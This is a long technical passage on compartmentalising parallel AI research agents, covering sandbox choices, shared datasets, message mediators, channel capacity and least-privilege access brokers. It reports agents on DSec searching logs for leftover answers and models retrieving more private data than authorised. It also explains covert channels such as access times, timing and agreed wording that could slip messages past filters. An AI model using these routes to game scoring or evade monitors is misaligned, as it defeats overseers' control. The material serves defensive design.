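Differences in start-up time hardly matter for research agents. DSec's containers have a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, and 2.4 seconds is 0.2% of that. Start-up time is important for systems that create a new environment for every snippet of code. *Sandlock* aims for less than 10 milliseconds because the Python call it confines may last only 50 milliseconds. Making start-up faster can also weaken the separation between environments. *Readie* (2026) notes that some existing designs let different requests share live memory.

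How much isolation slows an agent depends on the work. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, gVisor and Kata (another system that runs containers in virtual machines) were within 1% of Docker. Firecracker ran at half the speed, probably because the test setup used its four virtual processors badly. Isolation slows file access more. *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts gVisor's overhead at 20 to 40% for sequential reads. That would make little difference to an agent that waits one to three seconds for each model response, but it would noticeably slow a run that trains on a large dataset. Reading 2 TB at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, and a 40% overhead makes that 23 minutes for every pass.

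A DSec machine holds four times as many containers as microVMs, mainly because microVMs use more memory. Firecracker itself needs only about 3 MB per microVM, according to figures cited in *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023), but each microVM also runs its own kernel and may keep a second copy of file data that the host already has in memory. Huang and colleagues let microVMs share the host's copy of read-only layers, which cut peak memory use by 40.2%. This sharing weakens isolation, because a run may be able to tell from how quickly a file loads whether another run on the same host has recently read it.

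With only twelve agents, the operator can run a virtual machine for each compartment and a container inside it for each run. A1, A2 and A3 are already allowed to share information, so sharing a kernel does little harm, and a kernel crash stops at most three runs. A run with a different label, such as {A, D}, would need its own virtual machine. DSec also runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts a second barrier between an agent and the physical host.

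### One dataset for twelve runs

Suppose all twelve agents need the same 2 TB public dataset. Twelve full copies take 12 × 2 TB = 24 TB. One read-only copy with a 20 GB private layer for each run takes 2 TB + 12 × 0.02 TB = 2.24 TB, or 91% less. The saving shrinks as runs change more of the data. Large files can also eliminate it, because many copy-on-write systems copy a whole file when a run changes any part of it. If the dataset is a single 2 TB file, correcting one entry would require another 2 TB, far more than the private layer can hold, whereas the same correction takes 1 GB if the dataset is split into 2,000 files of 1 GB each.

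Sharing also saves time. Huang and colleagues replayed a fixed sequence of agent actions, varying only how the code and tools were delivered. The whole batch took 79 minutes when each environment unpacked its own copy and 45 minutes when all of them mounted shared read-only layers.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) applies copy-on-write to the memory of running programs. It splits a live session into branches that can try different actions, and each branch needs new memory only for the parts it changes. In a chip-design task, cloning a session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and sessions running side by side used 31 to 72% less memory. However, each branch starts with everything its parent had in memory. If A1 has read D's patient table, any branch of A1 starts with the label {A, D}, and any image saved from it has the same label.

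Branches of one run can also leak information to each other. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a filesystem in which the first branch to commit its changes invalidates the others, so an agent in an invalidated branch can tell that another branch has finished. This is harmless inside A, but A and B should not be branches of the same parent.

### When read-only sharing is one-way

Sharing a dataset is one-way if information can pass from the data to the runs but not between runs. The data must stay fixed while the runs last, and reading it must leave no trace that another run can observe. Read-only access isn't enough to ensure this, because the storage system may keep records of its own, such as file locks.

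Many filesystems record when each file was last read, and a file server may keep updating these times even if it refuses every write. If the dataset has 1,000 files and B1 can list their access times, A1 can send one bit per file by reading it or not, so it could send G's entire 1,000-bit answer key in a single pass. Even if A1 isn't trying to send anything, B1 can see from the times which part of the data A1 chose to use. Download counts and lists of recently opened files cause the same problem. The operator can turn these records off or keep them where no agent can read them.

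Writable caches are worse because they pass on content. Suppose that the first time any agent loads the dataset, a program converts it into a faster format and saves the result beside the original. B1 then finds A1's converted files, which reveal the settings A1 chose. If A1 made a mistake in the conversion, B1's replication will repeat it.

If each converted version takes 100 GB, a private cache for every run needs 1.2 TB, and one for each compartment needs 0.4 TB. The operator could also convert the data once before any agent starts and share the result read-only, which needs only 0.1 TB. This is best when the operator can predict the settings. Otherwise, a cache for each compartment hides A's choices from B and uses only modest extra storage.

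If all the private layers draw on one pool of disk space, an agent can also see the free space shrink as others write. Reserving a fixed 20 GB for each run prevents this and limits the damage from accidents. On DSec, an agent started a command that prints text forever, and the platform's record of its output grew to tens of gigabytes. The limit should therefore cover the platform's logs of a run as well as the files the run writes.

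### Sharing code through version control

Agents that write software together can use version control to exchange work without sharing a working directory. In Git, the most widely used system, a repository stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved version of the files with a short message. Each agent works in its own copy of the repository, called a clone, and pushes its finished commits to a common repository, from which the others pull them. Drafts and failed attempts stay in the clone unless the agent commits them. Guo and colleagues point out that Git suits text much better than large binary files, so the 2 TB dataset should stay in its read-only mount.

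*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which 16 agents worked this way. They had to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the processor can run) that could build the Linux kernel. Each agent had its own container and its own clone of the shared repository. No agent directed the others, and they could communicate only through that repository.

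An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name into the `current_tasks` folder and pushing it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent pulled the others' changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result and removed its claim. A new session then began in a fresh container.

The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. It could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one step of starting Linux on x86 machines. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes.

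Two agents often changed the same lines, but they could usually resolve the resulting merge conflicts. They had more serious trouble when they moved from test suites to the Linux kernel. A test suite contains hundreds of separate failures, so each agent could take a different one, but the kernel was a single large task that claim files couldn't divide. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

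Carlini solved this by having GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the smaller group, which the agent could narrow down further. Different random groups exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so he added automatic tests that every commit had to pass.

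The separate containers also protected agents from each other's mistakes. One agent accidentally killed every copy of its own command shell, which ended the loop that kept it working. If all 16 agents had run under one account on one machine, the same command could have stopped them all.

Clones keep each agent's unfinished work separate, but agents still share what they commit. All 16 agents pulled one another's commits, so they would all have the same label under the reading rule. Carlini wanted this sharing, and it would be right for the three agents inside A. But A and B each need their own shared repository, because even the list of claimed tasks would show B how A had divided up the replication.

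Two details need to change if the repository is also a boundary. Carlini mounted the common repository as a directory in every container, which is simple, but an agent that can write to that directory can change the stored history without going through Git. A server that accepts only new commits is safer. Git also keeps old versions, so if D1 commits the patient table by mistake and deletes it in the next commit, anyone who clones the repository still gets the table. When D's reviewer approves code for release, the operator should therefore export only the approved files and start a new history from them.

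### What deletion removes

Deleting A1's environment removes its private layer, its temporary files, its processes and whatever they held in memory. The next run starts from the original image, so frequent deletion also limits label creep, but the new run starts without anything the previous one learned. Carlini's agents spent significant time at the start of each session working out where the project stood, and he instructed them to keep detailed progress notes in the repository for later sessions.

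Deleting a run's environment doesn't delete what the run has sent to outside services, such as commits, log entries, uploaded packages, cached files and job records. In the 2026 incident, notes that agents had left in the package mirror were still there for later runs to find. The operator therefore needs a list of every service each run can write to and a rule for how long each service keeps what it receives. Deleting an environment doesn't cancel its credential either, so the operator should revoke the credential at the same time.

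Some state in the execution environment can also outlast a run. When DSec pauses a microVM, it saves the microVM's memory to a file, which the operator has to delete along with the run. For its shortest tasks, DSec reuses running containers and makes only a best effort to clean them between tasks. *Nanvix* avoids the problem by starting a new virtual machine for every request, which typically takes 28 milliseconds or less.

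Saved images need the most care, because they can pass one run's leftovers to thousands of others. DeepSeek has agents prepare environments for other agents to train in. Before saving an image, its platform, DSec, removes leftover data from the writable layer to keep reference answers out of the image. The agents that build environments also use different accounts from those that work in them. These precautions seem justified, since agents on DSec searched logs and platform files for leftover answers.

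Deleting a file usually frees its disk space without erasing the contents. FINOS recommends encrypting stored data with a different key for each type of agent. If each run had its own key, the operator could destroy that key when the run ended, making any remaining data unreadable.

The operator can check all of this with the two-run test by deleting A1's environment before launching B's fixed script on the same machine. If the script still distinguishes between A1's two secrets, something has survived the deletion.

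## Messages that pass through a mediator

Runs in separate environments still have to exchange some information. G has to receive predictions from A and B and tell them whether a submission was valid, and A needs the patient average that D's reviewer approved. Every message between compartments must pass through a mediator, which can reject, rewrite or delay it. This only works if the operator closes the other routes, for example with network rules that stop A's runs from connecting directly to G's.

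### One message from G to A

Suppose A1 submits 500 predictions and G2 finds a problem with them. G2 may reply only on a form with three fields: a verdict with 4 options, a reason with 8, and the affected part of the submission with 16. The mediator handles the reply in six steps:

1. It identifies the sender and the receiver. It takes the sender's identity from G2's credential, because G2 could write any name in the message.
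2. It checks the labels. G2 has read A1's predictions as well as the answer key, so its reply has the label {A, G}. A may hold only {A}, so whoever is responsible for G must have approved the release. They can approve this form once for all replies, because each reply carries so little.
3. It checks the form. Each field must contain one of the listed options and nothing else. The mediator then writes a fresh message from the three choices, so G2 can't hide anything in spacing or capital letters.
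4. It filters or rewrites any free text. This form has none.
5. It logs the original, the version it will deliver and its decision. Only the operator may read this log, since it contains messages from every compartment.
6. It delivers the reply at a fixed time. It confirms to G2 that it has accepted the message, but not when A1 reads it, because that would send information about A back to G.

The mediator sees messages from every compartment, so the operator has to trust it, and it should be as simple as possible. Ordinary code can check messages that follow a fixed form, but judging free text usually takes a language model, which a sender may be able to mislead.

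Even identifying the receiver can be difficult. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tracked seven channels through which information leaves an agent, including messages, tool requests, shared memory, logs and files. Only messages between agents and reads of shared memory came with a named receiver. A mediator can't tell who will open a log entry later, so it has to treat the log as a destination and apply the rules for everyone who can read it.

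### Four ways to connect agents

| Arrangement | Who receives a message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messaging | Any agent the sender chooses | Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and receivers can forward what they learn |
| Central hub | The hub, which passes it on | The hub sees everything |
| One-way reporting | A fixed receiver that can't answer | Nobody can ask for clarification |
| Shared board with write approval | Every reader, once a reviewer approves the post | A post must be safe for all readers, and it has to wait |

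In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the pattern of connections between agents affects leaks. They gave one agent a document containing personal details and had another seek information on the pretext that the task required it. Groups of four to six agents then talked for up to ten rounds. The researchers counted how many of the details a reader could find in, or infer from, the second agent's final message.

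With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker obtained an average of 25% of the details when everyone could talk to everyone, 23% with a hub and 13% in a chain. The hub average combines the 13% that an outer agent obtained from another outer agent through the hub with the 26% that the hub obtained when it was the attacker. The hub should therefore be a program that applies rules and has no research task of its own. In the chain, leakage fell with distance, from 22% for the neighbour of the agent with the document to 1% for the agent at the far end. With GPT-4o, every arrangement leaked between 1% and 5%, and the differences were too noisy to rank the arrangements.

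Ogundoyin and Ikram found a different ranking. They ran 485 corporate, financial, medical and legal tasks, with rules for which agents could know each fact. Some fact leaked in 61% to 63% of tasks under every arrangement, but the arrangement affected which agents received it. With seven agents and no attacker, a protected fact reached an agent outside the original pair in 35% of tasks with a hub, 44% with direct messaging and 50% in a two-level hierarchy.

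Liu and colleagues recommend hierarchies, but a hierarchy did worst in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study. The results probably differ because the two studies count different things. Liu and colleagues follow a single attacker, who may be several steps from the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram count a leak to any of the added agents, and a hierarchy has intermediate agents that receive facts just because they relay tasks. They also found that the choice of software framework alone could change leakage by a factor of 150. An operator has to measure what leaks, because a diagram of a system's connections doesn't show how safe the system is.

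Liu and colleagues tested only two-way links, so their figures don't cover one-way reporting. It may help, because a receiver that can't reply can't ask for confirmation. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's longer conversations, agents disclosed the protected fact in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with 1% to 3% of other turns. On the cluster, A and B could report to G this way until both had submitted.

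A shared board requires the most caution. If all four compartments can read it, only posts labeled ∅ may appear there without a release. One approval covers every reader, but if each of the twelve agents wrote ten posts a day and a reviewer spent three minutes on each post, reviewing would take six hours a day. Approval therefore suits finished results better than everyday conversation.

### Maris: checks inside the conversation

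Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard-by-Development*, built a mediator called Maris into AutoGen and LangGraph, two widely used toolkits for connecting agents. The developer writes a file of rules. Each rule typically names a sender, a receiver, the kinds of data that may not pass between them, and whether Maris should block the message, mask the forbidden data, or deliver the message with a warning. A proof tool checks the file for conflicting or repeated rules before any agent starts.

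Maris enforces the rules with reference monitors, which are checks placed between a program and whatever it is trying to reach. They cover messages between agents, broadcasts to a group, and exchanges with the language model, tools and users. When a rule applies, a local quarantined model reads the message and lists any forbidden data in it.

Cui and colleagues added Maris to three existing systems by changing 10 to 15 lines of code in each. They then made one participant an attacker that either recorded whatever information reached it or planted instructions to obtain more.

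| System | Attack success without Maris | Attack success with Maris | Tasks completed with Maris | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outreach | 90–96% | 0% | 100% | 41 s |
| Supply-chain planning | 81% | 0% | 100% | 2.5 s |
| Travel booking | 95–100% | 0% | 96–100% | 81 s |

All the agents in the hospital system shared one chat history, so the planner agent received patients' details in 90% of requests just by being in the group and had little need to attack. An operator can prevent much of this exposure, without adding delay, by not broadcasting messages.

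The zeros are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. The hospital tests used 50 requests, and seeing no leaks in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The attackers used standard planted instructions and did not adapt them to Maris. The rules list what may not pass, so Maris lets through anything the developer didn't think to name.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's own mediator, RECONS, had to protect a wider range of secrets, including diagnoses and legal strategies, and it let far more through. RECONS detects protected facts, then decides whether this receiver may have them, and changes the text only if not. It can replace an account number with another in the same format, so that software expecting an account number still works. It can also swap a name for a consistent pseudonym or cut a diagnosis.

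RECONS reduced the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3%. Removing every protected fact regardless of the receiver reduced it to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that the rules allowed, compared with 94.1% for RECONS, so checking the receiver is worth the effort. The detector had missed the facts involved in 95.5% of the remaining unauthorised disclosures, and a better decision step would not prevent these.

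Filters can also remove too much. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues had agents summarise meetings that included both a secret and public information. A single GPT-4o agent leaked the secret in 23% of summaries and left out public information in 12%. When one agent extracted the events, a second marked the private ones and a third wrote the summary, leaks fell to 5% but omissions rose to 20%. In one arrangement with Llama, a writer that saw only what another agent had judged to be public leaked the secret 0.5% of the time and left out public information 47% of the time.

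### SAMOS: checks on tool calls

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which checks tool calls instead of conversation. It is designed for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. Each tool has one label for the confidentiality of the data it reads and another for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. Both labels are either high or low. Every call goes through a gateway, which also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

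Ntousakis worked through a known weakness in a server that connects agents to GitHub. A developer asks an agent to handle the problems reported in a public repository, and one report contains instructions to copy private material into that repository. The agent's single credential covers both the public and the private repositories, so nothing separates them. With SAMOS, reading the public report marks the session as low, and the gateway refuses the agent's next attempt to read a private repository.

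This is stricter than the reading rule for labels, which would let the agent read the private repository and then block it from writing to the public one. On the cluster, SAMOS's policy would stop D1 from opening the patient table after it had read a public paper. Ntousakis proposes as future work letting a confidential session start a separate public session with a different agent. D1 could then have a helper that reads papers and sends it reports over a one-way channel.

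The thesis contains this one case study and no benchmark results. Somebody has to label every tool by hand, and a tool that reads both kinds of repository must either report which kind it has read or be split in two. Developers can also declare which files, programs and network addresses a tool needs, and the operator can build the tool's container to allow only those. The two-level labels are a more basic problem for this cluster. High and low can't keep A and B apart, so SAMOS would need sets of compartments as labels.

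### How much a message can carry

Unlike these filters, a form puts an upper limit on the information in a message. A sender that can choose among M different messages can convey at most log₂ M bits per message. G2's form allows 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 replies, so each reply carries at most 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 bits, and 20 forms a day carry at most 180 bits.

Free text can carry far more information than forms. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A 500-token note can therefore carry up to 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits, as much as 47 days of forms. Sensible prose carries much less, but the sender decides how much less, so the operator can't rely on the amount being below the maximum.

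In principle, one note could hold G's 1,000-bit answer key more than eight times over. The forms would take six days to carry the key, but over a three-day project they could still carry 540 bits, or 270 of the 500 answers. An agent that guessed the rest from four options would score about 65%. With two forms a day, G could reveal at most 27 answers in three days, and the expected score would be about 29%, against 25% for pure guessing. Limiting the number of forms is therefore as important as limiting how much each one can carry. Even two forms a day wouldn't protect D's patients, because two forms are enough to single out one of 4,200.

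The choice of when to send a message adds to these figures. If the mediator forwards each form immediately and the receiver can see the time to the nearest second, the timing of one form can carry log₂ 86,400, or about 16 bits, because a day has 86,400 seconds. This is more than the form's contents carry. The timing of 20 forms sent at different seconds in a day can carry about 267 bits, on top of the 180 in their contents. The timing of a free-text note can also carry about 16 bits.

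A mediator can remove this addition by collecting the forms and delivering them together at, say, six every evening. If the order of the forms has no legitimate meaning, the mediator can also sort them, which reduces the capacity of 20 forms from 180 bits to about 119. With daily delivery, A1 may wait most of a day to learn that its submission had an error, so the operator might prefer hourly deliveries and accept some leakage through the choice of hour.

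A content filter can't provide a limit like this. Suppose G2 and A1 agree that "the run finished" means yes and "the run has finished" means no. Both sentences are true and harmless, so a filter that looks for forbidden facts will pass both. Even a filter that rejected half of all possible 500-token notes would only lower the maximum from 8,500 bits to 8,499. To lower it to 9 bits, the filter would have to reject all but 512 notes, which would make it equivalent to a form.

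Having a second model rewrite each note would remove many choices of wording, but the sender would still choose which facts to mention, and it is hard to count how much information that choice can carry. The form's limit holds whatever convention the two agents use, because A1 can only see one of 512 possible replies.

### Leaks along a chain of agents

Information often passes through several agents, each of which may add confidential information of its own. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies how the resulting leaks add up. It measures a leak by the mutual information I(X; Y), which is how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

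In their model, n agents act once each, in a fixed order. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ. It sees that secret, some public input and the previous agent's output, and produces its own output Oᵢ. Asif and Amiri make three assumptions:

- Earlier secrets affect later outputs only through the outputs that agents pass along.
- The secrets are statistically independent of one another.
- Each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, so I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ.

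They then prove a limit on what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ.

For five agents that each leak one bit, the limit is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks grow as they move along the chain and that designers should guard the early agents most closely.

However, the same assumptions lead to a smaller limit. Let Tₙ be the total on the left, and separate out the last agent's secret:

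Tₙ = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).

The first term is at most εₙ. The second is what the final output reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows Sₙ. Those secrets can reach the final output only through Oₙ₋₁, so this term is at most Tₙ₋₁. Hence Tₙ ≤ εₙ + Tₙ₋₁, and repeating the step back to the first agent gives

Tₙ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Five agents that each leak one bit can therefore leak at most 5 bits in total through the final output. The doubling comes from the published proof, which counts the earlier leaks again at every step. A leak by an early agent adds no more to the total than one by a late agent. The total can still grow with every agent, so an operator who sets a limit for each agent also has to consider the number of agents.

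Asif and Amiri also trained small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, in chains of two to five agents. They compared training with and without a penalty on the estimated mutual information between each agent's output and its secret. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions.

| | 2 agents, no penalty | 2 agents, penalty | 5 agents, no penalty | 5 agents, penalty |
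|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated leak per agent | 0.49 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Attempts to infer a secret that failed | 42% | 81% | 21% | 70% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 95% | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The penalty made secrets much harder to infer but lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. The results don't confirm the doubling, because the experiments measured the average leak of each agent's own secret, which the theorem takes as given. The theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the secrets. The estimates also come from a trained network that can miss some of the dependence, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the leak is small.

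The theorem covers less than an operator would need because it assumes an observer who sees only the final output. Agents on a cluster see intermediate messages, communicate in both directions and can combine what they receive. The training method also requires access to the model's weights.

A capacity limit at the mediator works without any of this. If G's only output is one 9-bit form sent on a fixed schedule, that form reveals at most 9 bits about everything inside G, no matter how many agents in G contributed to it or how many in A pass it on.

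### Findings that no form anticipates

Suppose A1 discovers that 300 rows in a public dataset are duplicates, and that G probably built its answer key from the same rows. G's submission form accepts 500 predictions and has no field for reporting the duplicates. A form's designer can only include fields for what they expect, and research often depends on noticing something nobody expected. An "other" option would let A1 signal that something is wrong but not describe the problem.

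The operator can answer this objection by also allowing free-text notes that a person reviews. A1 selects "other" on the form and writes a note, which the mediator holds for the reviewer to release, reject or restate in their own words. Restating the note removes any code hidden in A1's wording, but not one hidden in its choice of what to report. If similar notes keep arriving, the operator can add their subject to the form. Doubling a field from 8 options to 16 lets each message carry only one more bit.

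How freely to use this route depends on the direction of the message. A note to G can't reveal the answer key, so the reviewer mainly has to check for mistakes and text that might influence the scoring. G could hide the whole key in an outgoing note, using a code that no reviewer would notice, so it should probably send no free text until scoring is over. Notes between A and B can wait in the queue until both have submitted.

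The reviewed route doesn't fully answer the objection. A1 has to recognise that a finding is worth a note, and an observation that seems minor to A1 might matter to an agent that never sees it. Reviewers also have limited time. With a quota of two notes per agent per day, the twelve agents could send at most 24 a day, which would take two hours to review at five minutes each.

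## Dividing tasks and granting data access by need

How many messages a mediator has to check depends partly on how the operator divides the work. One can draw a project as a graph, with a node for each task and an edge for each handover that one task needs from another. Each edge between tasks in different compartments becomes a message that somebody has to review, so a good division leaves few such edges.

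### Twelve tasks and eighteen handovers

Suppose a project tests one forecasting method on four problems: weather, road traffic, hospital admissions and recovery times. The last two use patient records. Each problem has three tasks: preparing the data, training a model and analysing the results. Training needs the prepared data, and the analysis needs both the data and the model, so each problem has three handovers. In the traffic problem, the training task also sends a list of broken records back to the preparation task, which makes 13 handovers so far.

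Five more transfers link the problems. The weather analysis passes its data-cleaning script to the traffic analysis, and the admissions analysis passes one to the recovery-time analysis. The recovery-time analysis then receives the results of the other three and compares all four sets of results.

If the operator assigns the tasks to four groups of three at random, each task shares its group with two of the other eleven, so any two tasks have a 2/11 chance of being in the same group. Each handover therefore has a 9/11 chance of crossing between groups, for an average of 18 × 9/11 = 14.7 crossings. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 7.4 hours. With one group per problem, five handovers cross and the reviews take 2.5 hours. No other division into threes has fewer crossings, because each group contains only three pairs of tasks and only one pair in this project has two handovers,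 so at most 13 of the 18 handovers can stay within groups.

| Division | Compartments | Handovers that cross | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Four of three tasks | 14.7 on average | 7.4 h |
| By subproblem | Four of three | 5 | 2.5 h |
| By research stage | Three of four | 13 | 6.5 h |
| By data source | Two of three, one of six | 3 | 1.5 h |

Dividing by research stage puts all the preparation in one compartment, all the training in another and all the analysis in a third. This does no better than chance, since a random division into three groups of four would average 13.1 crossings. This division can still make sense if the raw records are the main worry, because only the four preparation tasks see them. But whole datasets and trained models cross between compartments, and half an hour is probably too little time to review one.

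Dividing by data source puts both patient problems in one compartment of six tasks. Only three handovers cross between compartments, and none leaves the patient compartment, so no patient information gets out until the final result. But all six tasks can see both sets of records, whereas if the work were divided by subproblem, only three tasks could see each set.

The operator can't just minimise the number of crossings, because putting all twelve tasks in one compartment would eliminate crossings but provide no separation. A sensible approach is to decide first which tasks may see which data, and then look for the division with the fewest crossings. There are only 15,400 ways to divide twelve tasks into four groups of three, so a program can check them all. Drawing the graph correctly is harder, because research often creates unexpected dependencies. In Carlini's compiler project, work that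 had divided neatly into test failures became one large task when the agents reached the Linux kernel.

### A planner that sees everything

Many multi-agent systems have a planner that divides a job, sends each worker its part and combines the results. If one planner reads results from all four compartments, its label becomes {A, B, D, G}, and the writing rule stops it from sending A even a one-line instruction. If the operator exempts the planner from the rule, anything in D can reach A through the planner's next instruction, even if the planner copies no records. For example, if B finds that age explains its result and the planner then suggests that A look at age, the two replications are no longer independent.

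El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much private data planners and workers pass to each other. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, each with a set of private fields and a list of the few the task required. Any other field that appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final output counted as a leak. Across 4,979 runs on five models, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent doing the same work. Messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and shared memory in 46.7%.

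At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. Checking only the final outputs would miss the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs that had one. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may leak less. The count is also strict because it includes fields that reached another agent and went no further, but a test of compartments should count those as leaks.

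The operator could instead have the planner divide the work before it reads any results, and then give each compartment its own planner. An ordinary program can coordinate the four compartments from status reports. If each report is limited to one of four options, such as finished, failed or waiting, it carries at most 2 bits, and a full round from twelve tasks carries at most 24. A planner that knows this little will make worse plans when one result should change everyone's work. Alternatively, one planner could read everything but write only to the people running the project, who decide what to pass on.

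### A grant from request to expiry

Even in a well-divided project, agents sometimes need data from outside their compartment. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that static API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) are notorious for granting too much access, although narrowly scoped credentials already exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for granting access only when a specific action needs it, because agents don't know in advance which tools or data a task will require.

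Suppose A1 wants to know whether the effect it is replicating varies with age, and needs part of D's patient table. A broker, which is an ordinary program outside the model, handles the request:

1. The task states its need. The request names the table, three columns (age, treatment and outcome), read-only access and a reason. Ideally, a person writes it before A1 has read any outside text that could influence it.
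2. The broker identifies A1. Each run receives a start-up identity at launch, and can use it only to ask the broker for credentials. The run can then prove who it is without holding a master key.
3. The broker checks the request against the most that A may ever receive, and against A1's label. Reading the table requires the label {A, D}, so the broker refuses if A1's label is fixed at {A}. Whoever is responsible for D approves anything that the standing rules don't cover.
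4. The broker issues a credential for those three columns, at one data service, for two hours. The credential works only from A1's run, so another agent that finds it can't use it. If A1 starts a sub-agent, it can pass on the same access or less, but never more.
5. The data service checks the credential at every read, and logs the run, the columns and the number of rows.
6. After two hours the credential stops working, and A1 has to make a new request if it still needs the data.

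*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists similar requirements, and treats enforcement outside the model as the essential one.

Mistakes can still occur between approval and enforcement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying the recipient, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. Similarly, an approval for three columns could become permission to read D's whole database. An operator can catch this by using each new type of credential to attempt reads that the approval excludes.

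### Predicting what a task needs

The broker needs a way to decide which requests are reasonable. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict permissions from the text of a task. The dataset covered 15 possible permissions and 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Noyan held back 100 tasks for testing and weighted each permission by how dangerous it was.

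Giving each department only the permissions its staff might ever need removed 27.9% of the weighted risk of granting everything. Adding the task-level predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, but that figure also counts the removal of permissions that tasks needed. At its standard setting, the small model withheld a needed permission from 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, withheld a needed permission from 11% and granted an unneeded one to 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks and keep average precision at 0.90 or above (at least 90% of grants correct, averaged over the permissions). Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

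Research is probably harder to predict than office work. If an exploratory task needs ten separate permissions and the broker gets each right 95% of the time, all ten are in place in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that read-only access to a single code repository would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for public comment, lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

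Granting broad access and trusting the agent to use little of it is risky. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in eight settings with private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. The best predictor of how much extra data they retrieved was how specific the request was. This suggests that the operator should write "compare outcomes above and below age 65" instead of "look into the patients".

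*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between tools with just enough access and tools with more. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used excessive access less than 10% of the time, but many of the agents quickly switched to broader tools after a narrow one failed. If a busy data service rejects A1's first read, A1 may conclude that it needs wider access when it only needs to try again. The broker should therefore not count a failed attempt as evidence of need.

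*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes granting access in stages. A1 could start with the table's column names and a few invented rows, which are enough to write and test its analysis. It then looks for a plan that works with the access it already has, and asks for more only if it can't find one. A slightly different plan may not need a permission that the first one required. For instance, A1 might discover that D's approved code can report the effect for each of five age bands, so A1 never has to read a patient's row.

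Each stage may need somebody's approval, which takes time. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts what users would decide about access to their own data. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but only 66.9% of the time for users with no earlier decisions to learn from. A new research project would also start with little or no history of decisions. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that the access is safe, because people approve things they shouldn't.

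### What revocation leaves behind

Suppose that after an hour, D's owner withdraws A1's access. The data service refuses further reads, but the three columns are still in A1's context, in any file A1 saved and possibly in the weights of a model it trained. To remove them, the operator has to delete A1's private files and restart A1 from a copy made before the read, using the access log to identify one. The operator cannot recall what D's reviewer has already released to A.

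Short expiry times have the same limit. If the data service delivers 1,000 rows a second, A1 can read all 4,200 patients' rows in about four seconds, so it hardly matters for secrecy whether the credential lasts two minutes or two hours. A short lifetime mainly protects records added later and prevents old credentials from piling up. Restricting which rows and columns A1 can read does more to protect existing records.

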